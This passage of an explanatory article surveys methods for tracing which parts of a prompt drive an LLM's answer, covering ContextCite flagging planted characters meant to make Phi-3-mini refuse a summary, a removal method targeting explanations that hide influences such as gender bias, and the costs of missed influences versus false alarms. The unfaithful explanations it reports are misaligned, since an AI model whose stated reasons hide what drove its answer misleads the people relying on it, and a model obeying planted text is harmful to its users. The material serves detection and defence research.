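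ContextCite arguably succeeded in one case that looked like a failure. The attack used planted characters to try to stop Phi-3-mini from summarising an article about Tupper Lake, New York, but ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. Phi-3-mini refused to summarise the article even without the planted characters, so that sentence may well have caused the refusal.

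These results show that ContextCite can find an attack in a document known to contain one. Every reply has a most influential sentence, even when the document is harmless, so an automatic detector would also need a threshold and a measured false-alarm rate. Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose only that a person inspect the highest-scoring sentences.

### Removing what an explanation leaves out

An operator can remove everything the model didn't mention from the prompt, instead of predicting which parts had a hidden influence. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) illustrates hidden influence with an example from earlier research, in which GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman in 74% of trials, and in 70% when the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, but its explanations never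 gave gender as a reason.

Their method has four steps:

1. A helper model lists the separate pieces of information in the question.
2. The target model answers and explains its answer.
3. The helper removes every piece of information that the explanation doesn't credit.
4. The target model answers the shortened question without seeing its first reply, and the user receives this second answer.

Luo and colleagues first tested the method on questions where a hint had switched the model's answer, 100 for Qwen3.5-9B and 86 for Gemma-4-12B. They measured the correlation between the real effect of each piece of information and how often the explanations credited it. The method raised this correlation from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma. Telling the models to ignore the user's opinion raised it only to 0.48 and 0.57. However, each prompt had just two pieces, the question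 and the hint, so removing uncredited hints was almost guaranteed to improve the correlation.

A harder test used 100 questions from BBQ, a collection designed to reveal social bias. The table also includes a version that splits each question into smaller ones and answers each one separately. An influence counts as hidden if its effect ranks much higher than its share of the credit.

| Target model | Correlation before | After removal | Removal and splitting | Hidden influences before | After removal |
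|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 | 0.786 | 0.890 | 15 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 | 0.803 | 0.843 | 12 | 6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 | 0.819 | 0.801 | 19 | 10 |

The uncertainty intervals for the correlations overlap, so the evidence is weaker than on the hint questions. Removal didn't reduce the number of hidden influences for Qwen3.5-9B because that model credits different information each time it answers. The pieces removed therefore vary from run to run, which creates about as many hidden influences as it eliminates. Some of the counts may reflect trivial effects, since Luo and colleagues measured each effect relative to the others in the same question.

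The method can't correct an explanation that attributes the answer to something irrelevant. It can also delete a fact that the model needed but didn't mention. The measures only test whether explanations match answers, so they wouldn't show whether deleting that fact made the answer wrong.

### What a wrong prediction costs

Levy and colleagues propose using their forecasts to make decisions about individual answers, but they tested only the forecasts' accuracy. An operator might flag an answer that depends on one doubtful segment, such as an unsigned email. The forecast can help identify answers that depend on a segment, but someone still has to decide whether that segment is doubtful. Dependence on a segment is not by itself a reason to distrust an answer. In a word problem with five necessary facts, for example, removing any one of them changes the answer.

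The costs of the two kinds of error differ between uses.

| Use | Missed influence | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Checking an answer | The checker doesn't see the text that misled the model | The checker reads an extra sentence |
| Pruning a prompt | The new prompt lacks a fact the model needs | A distractor stays in |
| Locating planted text | The attack goes unnoticed | A person inspects a harmless sentence |
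| Flagging for review | A doubtful answer reaches the user | A reviewer checks a sound answer |

A false alarm usually does less harm than a missed influence, but false alarms can be far more numerous. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers depend on a doubtful segment. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' hint tests, Claude Opus 4.8 detected 62% of real influences with a false-alarm rate of 3%. At those rates, it would flag 124 of the 200 answers and miss 76, but it would also wrongly flag 294 of the other 9,800. Qwen3-8B, after training to predict its own changes of answer, detected 83% with a false-alarm rate of 53%. It would catch 166 of the 200 and wrongly flag about 5,200 others. Real queries would probably be harder, because the tests excluded influences of intermediate size.

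A forecaster can also put the effects in the right order but get their sizes wrong. Suppose the true effects of three segments are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the forecasts are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Someone who prunes the prompt to its two most important segments will still choose correctly, because pruning only needs a good ranking within each prompt. But an operator who flags answers with a forecast above 0.5 will miss the effects of 0.9 and 0.6. A fixed threshold needs a given forecast to correspond to the same size of effect in every prompt.

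Levy and colleagues' main measure, rank correlation across all prompts, guarantees neither. An operator could check both by measuring 100 new prompts directly. At 590 runs each, this would take 59,000 runs, less than 2% of the number used for the original labels. The operator could also use the results to correct forecasts that are consistently too high or too low.
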